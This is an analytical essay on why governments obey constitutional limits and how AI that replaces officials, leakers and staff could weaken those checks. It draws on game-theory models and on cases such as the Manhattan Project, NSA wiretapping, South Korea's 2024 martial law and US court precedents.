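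*Parchment and Politics* (Levinson 2011, Harvard Law Review) examines why governments obey constitutional limits. Constitutional lawyers usually answer that courts make the powerful obey, but this doesn't explain why "people with money and guns ever submit to people armed only with gavels", as another scholar quoted by Levinson puts it. Madison dismissed written rights as "parchment barriers" that majorities would ignore, and relied instead on the structure of government. Levinson points out that this works only if two things are true, and that Madison explained neither.

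One condition for constitutional limits to hold is that officials have an interest in defending their institution. Madison assumed that a senator would want a strong Senate. But politicians mostly succeed by getting policies enacted, so a senator from the president's party may gain more by helping the president than by guarding the Senate's powers. Levinson concludes that ambition has not protected the separation of powers in the way Madison intended.

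The structure must also be stable. If a president can ignore a rule against censorship, it is not obvious why he can't ignore the rule that creates the Senate, since both are text in the same constitution. Levinson argues, in outline, that structures become entrenched. People accept losing under a set of rules if they expect to win under it later, and over time they build careers, parties and businesses around the rules. Those who dislike the rules also find it hard to agree on a replacement. These reasons apply to people who expect to need the system in future, so they would matter much less to a president who expected never to lose again.

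Madison thought written rights could help against officials who turned on the public, because a plain breach would rouse a majority that had both "the political and physical power". In a footnote, Levinson calls this assumption about the majority's power peculiar, since minorities with better weapons or organisation have ruled for most of history. If officials had an automated army, a breach might still rouse the majority, but the majority would no longer be the stronger side.

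In a response published by the same journal, the law professor Josh Chafetz objected that Levinson's mechanisms are all about material interests. He argued that some of the commitment to constitutions comes from political morality, because people feel obliged to abide by what their community has decided. This sense of obligation could survive any amount of automation, since a president with a robot army may still think it wrong to use it. But only a few people would then be in a position to refuse an order on moral grounds, compared with thousands now.

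### A ruler and two groups

In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997), the political scientist Barry Weingast models the problem as a game. A ruler faces two groups of citizens and needs the support of at least one to stay in office. The ruler either respects both groups or abuses one or both, for example by seizing their property. Each group then decides whether to resist. If both resist, the ruler loses office and the abuse fails. If only one resists, the other's support keeps the ruler in office and the abuse goes ahead.

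The payoffs below are illustrative and not Weingast's own. In each round, holding office is worth 5 to the ruler, and each group starts with 10. An abuse moves 4 from the victim to the ruler, and a group that resists loses 1 whether or not it succeeds. If the ruler respects everyone, the ruler gets 5 and each group keeps 10. If the ruler abuses only group A, the results are as follows.

| Response to the abuse of A | Ruler | Group A | Group B |
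|---|---|---|---|
| Both resist | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Only A resists | 9 | 5 | 10 |
| Only B resists | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Neither resists | 9 | 6 | 10 |

If they play only once, B does better by staying quiet whatever A does, because it gets 10 instead of 9. A can work this out and would lose a point by resisting alone, so it doesn't resist, and the ruler takes its property and ends up with 9 instead of 5. Abusing both groups at once is riskier for the ruler, because each victim then gains by resisting if it expects the other to join in, so a careful ruler targets one group at a time.

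Suppose instead that the game repeats every year, with a new ruler whenever one falls, and that each group defends the other only as long as the other has always done the same. If B stays quiet while the ruler robs A, B saves 1 this year. But the alliance then ends, so the ruler can rob both groups every year from next year on, and B loses 4 each year. If B values each year at a fraction *d* of the year before, resisting is worth it when 4*d*/(1 − *d*) is at least 1, which means *d* is at least one fifth. Almost anyone who cares about the future at all meets that condition. A ruler who expects both groups to resist gets 0 from an abuse and 5 from keeping within the limits, so the ruler obeys them even if nobody is attached to the constitution.

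The same payoffs also allow a much worse outcome, in which each group expects the other to stand aside, neither resists, and the ruler robs both indefinitely. Which outcome a country gets depends on what people expect of each other, and a written constitution can help by giving both groups the same list of what counts as a breach. Most national constitutions last less than twenty years. *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution* (Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast, 2015) argues that the US Constitution has lasted partly because it supplies such focal points and partly because it lowers the stakes of politics, so that losing power is bearable.

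The model fits real cases fairly well. In a passage quoted on the economics website Econlib, Weingast writes that Madison and Jefferson feared in the late 1790s that the Constitution had failed, because the governing Federalist party was misusing its powers. In the election of 1800, enough Federalist voters agreed with Jefferson and switched sides to vote out their own president, John Adams. Like group B in the model, these voters gave up something of their own to stop an abuse of group A.

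Weingast also applies the model to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. The Stuart kings had moved against the Whigs with the support of the Tories. When James II turned on the Tories as well, the two parties united against him and he lost the throne. The two parties then wrote down what a monarch could not do. In *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* (2005), Weingast notes that constitutions often come out of crises like this one.

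### When the ruler needs nobody

Suppose that machines do the policing and collect the taxes, so the ruler stays in office whatever the groups do. Only the top row of the table changes. If both groups resist the abuse of A, the ruler still gets 9, while A gets 5 and B gets 9. Resisting now always leaves a group 1 worse off. A's promise of future help no longer gives B a reason to resist, because that help would be useless. In the only remaining equilibrium, the ruler robs both groups every year, getting a total of 13 each time, and neither group resists.

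Both groups could have the same constitution and agree on what counts as a breach. Outsiders might not notice the difference between them at first, because people don't resist in a well-run constitutional state or in a hopeless one.

Substitution would probably be partial for a long time, so suppose that joint resistance only sometimes brings the ruler down. A ruler who thinks one year ahead then gains by robbing both groups if the chance of falling is below about 62 per cent, because a 38 per cent chance of 13 is worth about 5, the payoff from restraint. The exact figure depends on invented payoffs. But whenever a ruler would gain more from successful abuse than from restraint, some risk of falling is worth taking, so limits can fail well before resistance becomes hopeless.

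The need for supporters may also explain why rulers find it in their interest to agree to limits in the first place. A leader fighting for power promises rewards to those who join, but is tempted to break the promises after winning. People know this and hesitate to join. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, shows that such a leader can recruit more support by organising the supporters into a court or council that could bring the leader down for cheating them. A leader who could win with machines instead of supporters would have no recruits to reassure, and so no reason to set up the council.

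### Fifty people or five

Weingast treats each group as a single player, but an order inside a government passes through many people. A simple model, again with purely illustrative figures, shows why the number of people could matter.

Suppose an order needs the cooperation of 50 people, any one of whom can stop it, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all 50 comply is 0.95^50, or about 8 per cent. If AI systems that always obey take over 45 of these jobs, the order needs only five people, and the chance that they all comply is about 77 per cent, even though each person is as likely to refuse as before.

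This model's weak point is its assumption that people decide independently. People in the same office read the same news, get the same legal advice and watch what their colleagues do. If all 50 always decided alike, the order would go through 95 per cent of the time, and reducing their number to five would make no difference.

The truth is likely to lie between these extremes. Suppose that nine orders in ten look routine and each person refuses them with probability 0.01, while one in ten looks outrageous and each person refuses it with probability 0.41. The average is still 0.05. About 54 per cent of all orders then get past 50 people, and about 86 per cent get past five. Outrageous orders almost never get past 50 people, and they get past five only 7 per cent of the time. So a few people may be enough to stop a plainly outrageous order. Having more people matters more when an order looks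 routine, such as one for selective tax audits, and only one person in a hundred sees what is wrong with it.

Rulers can also replace people who refuse. If each candidate for a job refuses with probability 0.5 and the ruler may try three, someone complies 87.5 per cent of the time. Replacement is especially damaging to the check when refusals are rare. In the original example, with 50 posts and a refusal rate of 0.05, letting the ruler try three people for each post raises the chance of success from 8 per cent to more than 99 per cent. If half of all candidates refused, three tries for each of the 50 posts would still succeed only about once in 800 attempts. A large bureaucracy is therefore a strong barrier if many of its members object or if replacing them is slow. It is a weak one if objectors are few and the ruler has time. (How often people do refuse wrongful orders is a matter for experiments.)

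AI changes both of these qualifications. A ruler with a machine that can do the job doesn't need to search for a third candidate. And 50 copies of one model, given the same order and the same information, will tend to decide alike, so an office full of them offers closer to one chance of refusal than to 50. If the model's makers have successfully trained it to refuse illegal orders, every copy refuses, which is a stronger check than any human office could provide, but if the training has a gap, every copy has the same gap.

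### The Saturday Night Massacre

In October 1973 President Nixon wanted to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate burglary and its cover-up. Cox had demanded tapes of White House conversations and would not accept a compromise. Under the Justice Department's rules only the attorney general could dismiss him, so on Saturday 20 October Nixon ordered the attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to do it. Richardson, who had promised the Senate that he would protect Cox's independence, resigned instead. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and was out of office the same evening. Robert Bork, the third in line, then signed the letter dismissing Cox.

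As a barrier, the two refusals achieved almost nothing. Nixon needed one signature and got it on his third try, within hours.

After the resignations, hundreds of thousands of telegrams of protest reached Washington, and members of the House introduced resolutions to impeach the president. On the following Tuesday Nixon's lawyer told the court that he would hand over the tapes Cox had asked for. By 1 November there was a new special prosecutor, Leon Jaworski, who demanded more tapes and won his case in the Supreme Court the next July. Nixon resigned in August 1974. The tapes might have come out anyway, but the resignations of Richardson and Ruckelshaus made the dismissal much more damaging to Nixon. Both men were Republicans whom Nixon had chosen himself, so when they gave up their jobs over the order, other Republicans found it hard to call the outcry partisan. In Weingast's terms, they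 helped group B to recognise an abuse.

Even with AGI, an official could still refuse to sign an order as long as the law requires that official's signature. AGI threatens refusals by lower-level staff, such as a database administrator who will not run a query and tells a reporter why. An AI agent might decline the same query more reliably than the administrator would, but its refusal could go unread in a log.

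### Rivals with AI of their own

Hume, La Boétie and Arendt each argue that rulers depend on the people who carry out their orders. Their arguments give the clearest grounds for expecting every check to weaken if machines replace those people. The theory of the winning coalition implies the same wherever a ruler can escape elections. Weingast's and Myerson's models also imply it, but only if the ruler is the one who has the machines.

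That assumption matters because the limits can hold if groups A and B have their own AI systems which, used together, could defeat or disable the ruler's. The ruler still needs nobody's support, but joint resistance works again, and the top row of the table returns to 0, 9 and 9. The ruler is deterred by the prospect of losing power, and rivals with comparable technology can create that prospect. This is close to what Madison had in mind. A Congress, a group of states or an opposition party with good AI would have means of defence in proportion to the danger, and the ambition to use them.

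Rivals who have the means to constrain a government must also act together. *Elite Collective Agency and the State* (Ertürk, 2019) assumes that a government's threats are credible only if it can carry them out without too much harm to itself, and argues that elites can increase that harm if they coordinate. A government that depends on four AI suppliers can easily punish one for refusing a contract, but it would lose its AI if it punished all four. Elites have mixed feelings about limiting the state's power, though, because they also want it to be strong enough to discipline those among them who break ranks.

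Levinson's doubt about Madison also applies to AI, since nothing guarantees that the people who hold it will compete. The majority in Congress may belong to the president's party, and the head of an AI company may prefer doing business with the government to opposing it. Madison's remedy for collusion was a country with a great many interests and sects, where he thought rights were safest. The most capable AI models come from only a handful of companies, far less variety than Madison had in mind.

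Even a stable balance among the holders of AI would protect only the holders. Suppose a third group, C, has no significant AI. A defended B because B could one day return the favour. C can't, so neither A nor B has a selfish reason to defend it, and the ruler can rob C without opposition from either. Catholics in England after 1688 were in a similar position. The Whigs and Tories who had joined forces against James II secured their own rights in the Bill of Rights of 1689, which also barred Catholics from the throne and reserved the right to bear arms to Protestants.

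## Legislatures, leaks and the press in three past cases

Weingast's model doesn't include how long a check takes to act, but it matters a great deal whether that is hours or several years. Three cases give some idea of the range. In each, a government acted secretly or by surprise, and somebody eventually stopped it, exposed it or changed the law.

| What the government did | Who acted | How long it took | Result |
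|---|---|---|---|
| Built an atomic bomb in secret, from summer 1942 | Scientists and Congress | About four and a half years | A civilian commission replaced the Army |
| Intercepted calls and emails without warrants, from October 2001 | Justice Department lawyers | 29 months | Changes to the programme, which stayed secret |
| | A leaker and the New York Times | 50 months | Public exposure |
| | Congress | 81 months | A law authorising much of the practice |
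| Declared martial law in South Korea, 3 December 2024 | The National Assembly | 2 hours 35 minutes | A vote that ended martial law |
| | The Constitutional Court | Four months | Removal of the president |

### Money for a bomb

The US Army took over the effort to build an atomic bomb in the summer of 1942. At first the Roosevelt administration paid for it with money Congress had approved for other purposes, such as the work of the Army Corps of Engineers. By 1944 officials feared that Germany was ahead, and they wanted more money than they could quietly divert. Secretary of War Henry Stimson and a few colleagues met privately with congressional leaders and asked them to hide $800 million in a military spending bill and discourage questions about it. Catie Edmondson, who covers Congress for the New York Times, describes this request in Statecraft's interview *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*.

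The money went into an item called "expediting production", and only seven or eight members of Congress knew what it was for. A caller told one senator about the secret meeting an hour beforehand and instructed him not to tell even his staff where he was going. Edmondson read the floor debates on the bill and found that nobody had asked about the item.

The project's spending was easier to hide than the project itself. In February 1945, Robert Patterson, Stimson's deputy, reported in his *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* that the project had spent $1.2 billion and employed 120,000 people, and that members of Congress were hearing about it from their constituents. Albert Engel, a Republican from Michigan who paid for his own trips to inspect military sites, was threatening to demand an investigation. Patterson told Engel it had been indiscreet to dictate a letter on the subject to a stenographer.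 He then advised Stimson to show Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which Patterson thought would satisfy Engel "for the time being". Engel eventually visited the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, after asking for more than a year.

Stimson persuaded Harry Truman, then a senator running an inquiry into wartime waste, to drop his questions about the project, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*. Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. By then the physicist Klaus Fuchs had been passing the project's secrets to the Soviet Union for years, so Stalin knew more about the bomb than almost anyone in Congress did.

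Newspapers mostly kept quiet about the Manhattan Project because the government asked them to. In June 1943 Byron Price, the director of the Office of Censorship, asked editors not to mention "atom smashing, atomic energy, atomic fission, atomic splitting" or anything equivalent, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Media Censorship*. Compliance was voluntary, as the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) explains in *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks*, and some editors did not comply. History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project* describes one lapse and calls the Army's atomic weapon something of an "open secret" in Washington. The official history records more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014).

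None of these leaks started a public debate. When House Speaker Sam Rayburn caught a colleague telling a reporter about the $800 million, he told the reporter that a good American would not write about it, and the reporter didn't.

The check that worked on the Manhattan Project came after the bomb had destroyed two cities. In October 1945 the War Department backed a bill that would have let serving officers help run atomic energy in peacetime. Scientists from the project went to Washington to oppose it and founded the Federation of American Scientists, which, as Forethought notes, supported a rival bill from Senator Brien McMahon. Truman signed a version of that bill, the Atomic Energy Act, in August 1946, and a commission of five civilians took over from the Army the following January. The Act also required the commission to keep a new joint committee of Congress informed.

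This was a real but limited gain for Congress. The president appointed the commissioners, so control moved mostly from one part of the executive to another. The same Act created a category of secret information called "restricted data", which *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes as new and sweeping.

The scientists had influence because they knew what the project had done and because the government still needed them. Forethought wants AI researchers to use the same kind of influence while they have it, and proposes that employees of AI companies individually pledge to refuse certain uses of their work. Such a pledge gives employees much less influence once AI does most of the research.

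It is unclear whether a president could hide an AGI project in the budget today. Many people in Congress told Edmondson that nothing like the 1944 manoeuvre could happen now, because somebody would tell the press. Edmondson was less sure, since senior members of the national security committees tend to be discreet. American intelligence agencies already have large secret budgets, a practice that the journalist Tim Weiner traces to the "expediting production" item.

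A president may not need to hide anything in the budget, though. In 1944 only the government could pay for a bomb, but private companies are paying for the data centres and training runs that AGI would require. A government with early access to their models gets most of the benefit without asking Congress for the money to build them. Congress can still attach conditions to the budgets of agencies that use the models, but it has to know what to forbid.

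### Wiretapping without warrants

On 4 October 2001 President George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA to intercept some international calls and emails of people in the United States without a warrant. The NSA also collected bulk records of who had contacted whom. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 required warrants from a special court for much of this. Bush renewed the order about every 45 days, and each time the attorney general certified that it was lawful.

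That signature gave the Justice Department a way to object. Jack Goldsmith took over the Office of Legal Counsel in October 2003 and concluded that parts of the programme had no sound legal basis. By March 2004 the attorney general, John Ashcroft, was in intensive care, and his deputy, James Comey, refused to sign the renewal. On the evening of 10 March the White House counsel and the president's chief of staff went to the hospital to get Ashcroft's signature instead, but he also refused.

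Bush renewed the programme the next day with only the counsel's signature. Comey, the FBI director Robert Mueller and several other officials prepared to resign. Bush met Comey and Mueller on 12 March and agreed to make changes. The NSA stopped collecting internet records in bulk, but resumed in July under an order from the surveillance court.

Richardson and Ruckelshaus gave up their jobs in 1973, and the public knew within hours. In 2004 the threat of resignations was enough to change the programme, and the public heard nothing because nobody had to resign. But such a threat works only if the president expects resignations to become public and hurt him politically, as they surely would have in an election year.

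Congress did little at this stage because so few of its members knew about the programme. Senator Jay Rockefeller, one of the few the White House had briefed, told the vice-president in a handwritten letter in July 2003 that he could not evaluate it without consulting staff or lawyers, which the secrecy rules forbade. He kept a sealed copy of the letter to prove later that he had objected. A briefing on a classified AI system would probably go no better under such rules, because a senator would need even more technical help.

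The newspapers learned of the programme from an insider. Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer whose office prepared applications for surveillance warrants, noticed that some cases bypassed the usual procedure. In the spring of 2004 he called the New York Times from a payphone. The paper's reporters, James Risen and Eric Lichtblau, had a draft before that November's presidential election, but the White House argued that publication would help terrorists, and the editors chose to hold the story. They published it on 16 December 2005, when Risen was about to reveal the programme in a book. Voters had therefore re-elected Bush without knowing about the programme, and the government had needed only to persuade a few editors to delay the story.

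Lawsuits followed, and almost all of them failed. A federal judge in Detroit ruled the programme unlawful in August 2006, but an appeals court dismissed the case because the plaintiffs could not prove that the NSA had listened to them. An Islamic charity got further because the government had accidentally sent it a secret document about surveillance of the charity. Its two lawyers won damages of about $20,000 each in 2010, but an appeals court overturned the award two years later.

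In July 2008 Congress passed the FISA Amendments Act. It let the government target foreigners abroad without individual warrants, even when those foreigners were talking to Americans, as long as the surveillance court approved the general procedures each year. It also protected the telephone companies from the dozens of lawsuits against them. Nobody went to prison for running the programme. FBI agents searched Tamm's house, but prosecutors never charged him.

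The programme ended up with a statute, a court and a public debate, none of which it had in 2001, and a defender of the checks can call that a success. But if checks are supposed to stop the executive from acting unlawfully, they mostly failed, since the executive did so for years and then got permission. An AGI project could follow the same path. A government that had relied on an unlawful AI system for seven years would have reorganised its work around it, and Congress would be under great pressure to legalise the system.

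### Six hours in Seoul

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law at 22:27 on 3 December 2024, accusing the opposition, which had a majority in the National Assembly, of anti-state activities. His decree banned political activity and put all media under military control, as the Australian Institute of International Affairs recounts in *2024 Martial Law Crisis in South Korea and Democratic Resilience*. The constitution lets the Assembly end martial law by a majority vote, but holding that vote depended on enough members reaching the chamber before soldiers did.

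Won (2025), in *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*, names some of the officers who slowed the soldiers down. Colonel Kim Moon-sang, who controlled the airspace over Seoul, delayed the troops' helicopters by 40 minutes. He refused three times to let them through because their crews would not clearly explain why they were flying. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun was ordered to bring the lawmakers out, but told his men to wait on the far side of a bridge. All seven members of a military legal office objected to an order to seize the election commission's servers.

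Kwak Jong-keun, the head of the special forces, had sent troops to the Assembly but said he ignored the order to drag lawmakers out. He judged the order "clearly illegal", Bloomberg reported in *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order to Drag Out Lawmakers* (2024). The defence ministry later honoured 15 service members for refusing or delaying orders, according to Amnesty International's *A 6-hour lesson from Korea* (2025).

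Most people did not refuse outright. The police chief, Cho Ji-ho, sent officers to close off the Assembly but would not help arrest its members. His actions fit both Won's account, which lists him among those who objected, and the prosecutors' charge that he took part in the insurrection.

Lawmakers livestreamed their progress. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, filmed himself climbing a fence and asked people to come and help, and millions watched. Thousands came, and some blocked military vehicles and helped members over the walls. At 01:02 the 190 members who had got in voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon lifted it a few hours later.

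People who have studied that night disagree about what decided it. *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration* gives nearly all the credit to the soldiers' restraint. The political scientist Stephan Haggard (2025), in *Rethinking South Korea's Failed Martial Law Declaration*, puts more weight on the legislature, doubts within the president's party and peaceful protest. The Constitutional Court credited "public resistance and the passive execution of duties by the military and police", in the translation Korea Pro published as *Full text* (2025).

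An earlier case suggests that the South Korean Assembly's 2024 vote to lift martial law would not have been enough on its own. In 1952 the president ignored an Assembly resolution to lift martial law, according to ICONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience*. The Assembly used much the same power both times, but in 2024 soldiers, police and officials treated its vote as binding.

An AI doing Colonel Kim's job might also have refused the helicopters, since software is good at enforcing procedure and the information his procedure required was missing. But the martial law commander would then have looked for somebody who could change the AI's settings, and one compliant administrator could have opened all the airspace. Soldiers facing a crowd can also feel shame, which a robot would lack. One politician grabbed a soldier's rifle and shouted "Aren't you ashamed?" until the soldier backed away.

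The Assembly's first attempt to impeach Yoon failed because most of his party boycotted the vote. A second attempt succeeded on 14 December with votes from some of the party's members, and the Constitutional Court unanimously removed him from office on 4 April 2025. The court found that he had violated the constitution, including by using troops to obstruct the Assembly and sending them into the election commission without a warrant.

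Even arresting Yoon required his bodyguards' cooperation. On 3 January 2025 they stopped investigators from reaching him. When the investigators came back twelve days later, most of the guards stood aside.

A Seoul court found Yoon guilty of leading an insurrection and sentenced him to life in prison (Connor, 2026, *South Korean court hands life sentence to ex-president Yoon*). The appeal court will rule on 26 January 2027 (Yoon Min-sik, Korea Herald, 2026, *Appellate ruling for Yoon Suk Yeol's insurrection to be made on Jan. 26*), and the prosecution is seeking the death penalty. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence, partly for using his guards to resist arrest (ICTJ, 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court Upholds Prison Sentence for Yoon*). On 4 December an appeal court gave him 23 years, down from 30, for sending drones over Pyongyang to create a pretext for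 martial law (Xinhua, 2026, *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years*).

The courts also punished those who passed on his orders. The former interior minister, Lee Sang-min, had relayed instructions to cut off water and electricity to critical news organisations, but martial law ended before anyone carried them out. Newsday reported that he was sentenced to seven years, and an appeal court later raised the term to nine (The Standard's *Seoul court extends ex-minister's term in martial law case*). The Supreme Court ordered a retrial for the former prime minister, Han Duck-soo, but held that he took part in the insurrection through acts that included pressing ministers to sign the decree (Xinhua's *S. Korea's top court overturns ruling, orders retrial* (2026)).

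Such sentences give the next minister a selfish reason to refuse. They would not deter an AI agent, although they might worry the person instructing it.

### How far three cases can go

South Korea was unusual in stopping a self-coup, in which a leader already in office illegally seizes power from other parts of the government. The Associated Press article *South Korea's democracy held after a 6-hour power play* (2024) reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Penn State counted 46 self-coups since 1945 and found that about 80 per cent succeeded. Few of the 46 happened in rich, established democracies, so the figure is not a forecast for the United States.

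Secret programmes pose a worse problem, because only those that became public can be chosen as cases. The wiretapping programme ran for 50 months before it was exposed, but nobody can calculate an average delay without knowing how many programmes have stayed secret.

We also can't separate the effects of the different checks using these three cases, as the disagreement about Seoul illustrates, because the circumstances differed too much. Officials could use a world war to justify keeping the atomic bomb project secret, while many Koreans remembered military rule and recognised at once what was happening. Haggard notes that gradual backsliding is now a more common threat to democracy, and it doesn't happen in a single night that people can watch live.

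And none of these governments had machines that could replace its staff, so the cases can only reveal which people the checks relied on.

### The right to publish and the need for a source

American newspapers have strong legal protection against censorship, largely because of a case that began with another leak. In 1967 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, commissioned a secret history of American policy in Vietnam. The history was about 7,000 pages long and showed that successive administrations had misled the public about the war. Daniel Ellsberg, one of the 36 analysts who worked on it, photocopied the study and offered it to several senators, who would not release it. He then gave it to the New York Times, which began publishing it on 13 June 1971.

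The Nixon administration obtained a court order that stopped the paper after three instalments. The Washington Post got its own copy and started publishing as well. On 30 June the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *New York Times v. United States* that both papers could go ahead. The court held that a government seeking to stop publication in advance carries a heavy burden of justification, and that the administration had not met it.

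Several justices still thought a court could stop publication in an extreme case, and some suggested that the government might prosecute newspapers after they had published. The decision also did not protect Ellsberg, who faced up to 115 years in prison. The judge in his case dismissed the charges in 1973, after learning that a secret White House unit had burgled the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist.

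The law protects a newspaper that already has leaked documents much better than it protects the person who leaked them. The disputes of 2025 and 2026 mostly concern reporters' access to officials and the risks to their sources, where legal protection is weaker.

In February 2025 the White House barred the Associated Press from the Oval Office and other small events because the AP would not call the Gulf of Mexico the "Gulf of America". A judge ordered the White House to restore access in April, but in June a divided appeals court let it resume much of the exclusion while the case continued. That October nearly all the major news organisations handed in their Pentagon passes rather than accept rules under which a reporter who solicited unauthorised information could lose accreditation. The New York Times sued over the rules in December.

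Pressure on sources is more serious than the loss of a press pass, since reporters without a pass can still telephone people. In April 2025 the attorney general, Pam Bondi, withdrew Biden-era rules that had largely stopped prosecutors from seizing journalists' records in leak investigations. In January 2026 FBI agents searched the home of Hannah Natanson, a Washington Post reporter who covered the federal workforce, and took her phone and computers. They were investigating a government contractor whom prosecutors accused of taking classified documents home. A magistrate judge soon told the government to pause its examination of the devices, but by then officials who had written to Natanson had reason to worry.

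### Fewer people to talk

In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) argue that AI would make such leaks rarer still. They list scandals that came out only because employees or officers spoke up, including the Pentagon Papers, the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib and Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about the NSA. They say government AI systems will necessarily be built to protect secrets and will not report wrongdoing by default. Officials may therefore give AI the work they most want to keep secret.

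The NSA has already tried to replace staff with ordinary software. Snowden had been a system administrator, a job that gave him access to a huge range of files. Two months after his first disclosures, the agency's director, Keith Alexander, said that it planned to cut about 90 per cent of its roughly one thousand system administrators by automating their work. Alexander said this would make the agency's networks more secure, and it may well have done so.

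A project that cuts its staff still has people who could leak. The Manhattan Project had roughly one leak investigation for every 80 people on its payroll in early 1945. At that rate, an AGI project with a thousand staff would have about a dozen investigations. However, many of the wartime cases were only loose talk, and most of the workers could not have explained what they were building. A small group running an AGI project might know far more, which would make each member a better source than a machine operator at Oak Ridge. But investigators would also have far fewer suspects to check after a leak, and potential leakers would know that.

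The Pentagon Papers show how much a leak can depend on the number of people working on a project. McNamara's study occupied 36 people for about a year and a half, and one of them leaked it. An AI system could write a comparable history from the same archives without human analysts, and McNamara might then have been the only person to read it.

### Traces without a leaker

A sceptic can reply that reporters do not always need an insider. An AGI project would need land, buildings, chips and a lot of electricity, all of which leave records. The research group Epoch AI already tracks large data centres with satellite images and building permits. A gap in published research can also point to secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing in American and British journals. He concluded that the physicists who used to write them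 were working on a bomb, and told Stalin in a letter.

AI also makes such traces much easier to find. In 2023 the New York Times used an AI tool to search satellite images of southern Gaza for craters from 2,000-pound bombs, and reporters checked the results by eye. A small newspaper could use similar tools on years of contracts, company accounts and court filings. Forethought suggests automatically tracking government orders and purchases, and systematically filing freedom of information requests. It acknowledges that this would be hardest for classified work, which may matter most.

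Satellite images can locate a data centre, so a government would probably struggle to build AGI without anyone noticing. But the images can't show whether the computers inside are planning hospital budgets or listing the president's critics. The NSA's wiretapping was also hard to recognise from outside. Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, saw a room in the company's San Francisco office that ordinary employees could not enter, and he had documents about the equipment that copied internet traffic into it. His job put him in a position to understand what the room was for, which people walking past the building could not have known.

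Critics whom a government harasses can also be sources for the press, because they experience the harassment directly. In July 2022 the New York Times reported that the tax authorities had picked both James Comey and his former deputy at the FBI, Andrew McCabe, for a rare and unusually intensive audit. President Trump had repeatedly attacked both men. The tax agency said that it chose people for these audits at random, and an inspector general later found no misconduct in the selection. The reporters had learned of the audits without a leak from inside the agency, but they could not establish from two cases why anyone had been chosen. They would have needed the full list of people audited, and federal law keeps tax records confidential.

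## Courts: what they can review and whether they are obeyed

A court can obtain records that reporters can't. If Comey or McCabe had sued over his audit, a judge could have ordered the IRS to produce its selection records and made officials explain them under oath. This would have worked only if the judge accepted the case and the IRS obeyed.

### Four defeats for presidents

Anyone who expects courts to restrain a state AGI project can point to four strong precedents.

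In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Eight weeks later, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do it. *Remedies for a Constitutional Crisis* (Baude, Bray and Levy, 2026) notes that Truman denounced the ruling in private but obeyed it. A president who seized an AI laboratory without authority from Congress would have to get round this precedent.

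In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), the military was holding an American citizen without charge as an enemy combatant. The court held that he was entitled to contest the government's claims before a neutral decision-maker. In *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008), the court struck down part of an act of Congress and let foreign prisoners at Guantánamo Bay challenge their detention through habeas corpus, the procedure by which a prisoner asks a judge to decide whether the imprisonment is lawful.

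The fourth precedent is the Supreme Court's tariff ruling of February 2026. President Trump had imposed tariffs on most of the world in 2025 under a 1977 emergency powers law. The justices ruled six to three that the law does not authorise tariffs, although the court has a conservative majority and the tariffs were central to his economic policy. On the day of the ruling, Trump announced replacement tariffs under another statute.

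In all four cases the plaintiffs knew exactly what the government had done to them. The steel companies had lost control of their mills, the prisoners were in cells, and the importers had receipts for the tariffs they had paid. The government also lost the steel and tariff cases partly because Congress had not authorised its actions. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in his *Youngstown* opinion, which later courts have treated as the standard guide, that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action. If Congress voted to fund and authorise an AGI project, *Youngstown* would mostly help the government.

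The courts also took very different amounts of time. The steel case took eight weeks and the tariff case about a year, while Lakhdar Boumediene had been held at Guantánamo for more than six years when he won.

### Suing over a secret programme

A plaintiff in a federal court needs standing, which means showing that the defendant has caused them a concrete injury or is about to. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights workers challenged the 2008 law that had legalised much of the NSA's wiretapping. They often spoke to foreigners the NSA was likely to target, but they couldn't prove that the agency had listened to them, because the list of targets was secret.

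The Supreme Court ruled against them by five votes to four. It said their injury depended on too many guesses: that the government would target their contacts, use this law to do so, get the surveillance court's approval, succeed in intercepting something and catch one of their own conversations. Someone who suspected an AI system of ranking the president's critics would have to rely on a similar series of guesses.

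A leak can give plaintiffs the evidence they need to show standing. Just over three months after the ruling, Edward Snowden disclosed a secret order that required a Verizon company to hand over its customers' call records. The American Civil Liberties Union was a customer, so it could sue, and in 2015 an appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised the bulk collection. If AI makes leaks rarer, fewer plaintiffs will have standing.

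Even a plaintiff with standing may be unable to get the evidence. Under the state secrets privilege, the government can withhold information whose disclosure would endanger national security, and courts dismiss some cases as a result. The modern rule comes from *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), in which the widows of three civilians killed in a bomber crash asked for the accident report. The Air Force said the report would reveal secret equipment, and the Supreme Court let it withhold the report without a judge reading it. When the report was declassified decades later, it contained a good deal about poor maintenance and very little about the equipment. The head of the department has to claim the privilege after personally considering the matter, so AI could draft the claim but couldn't lawfully make it, though a busy secretary might sign whatever the system drafted.

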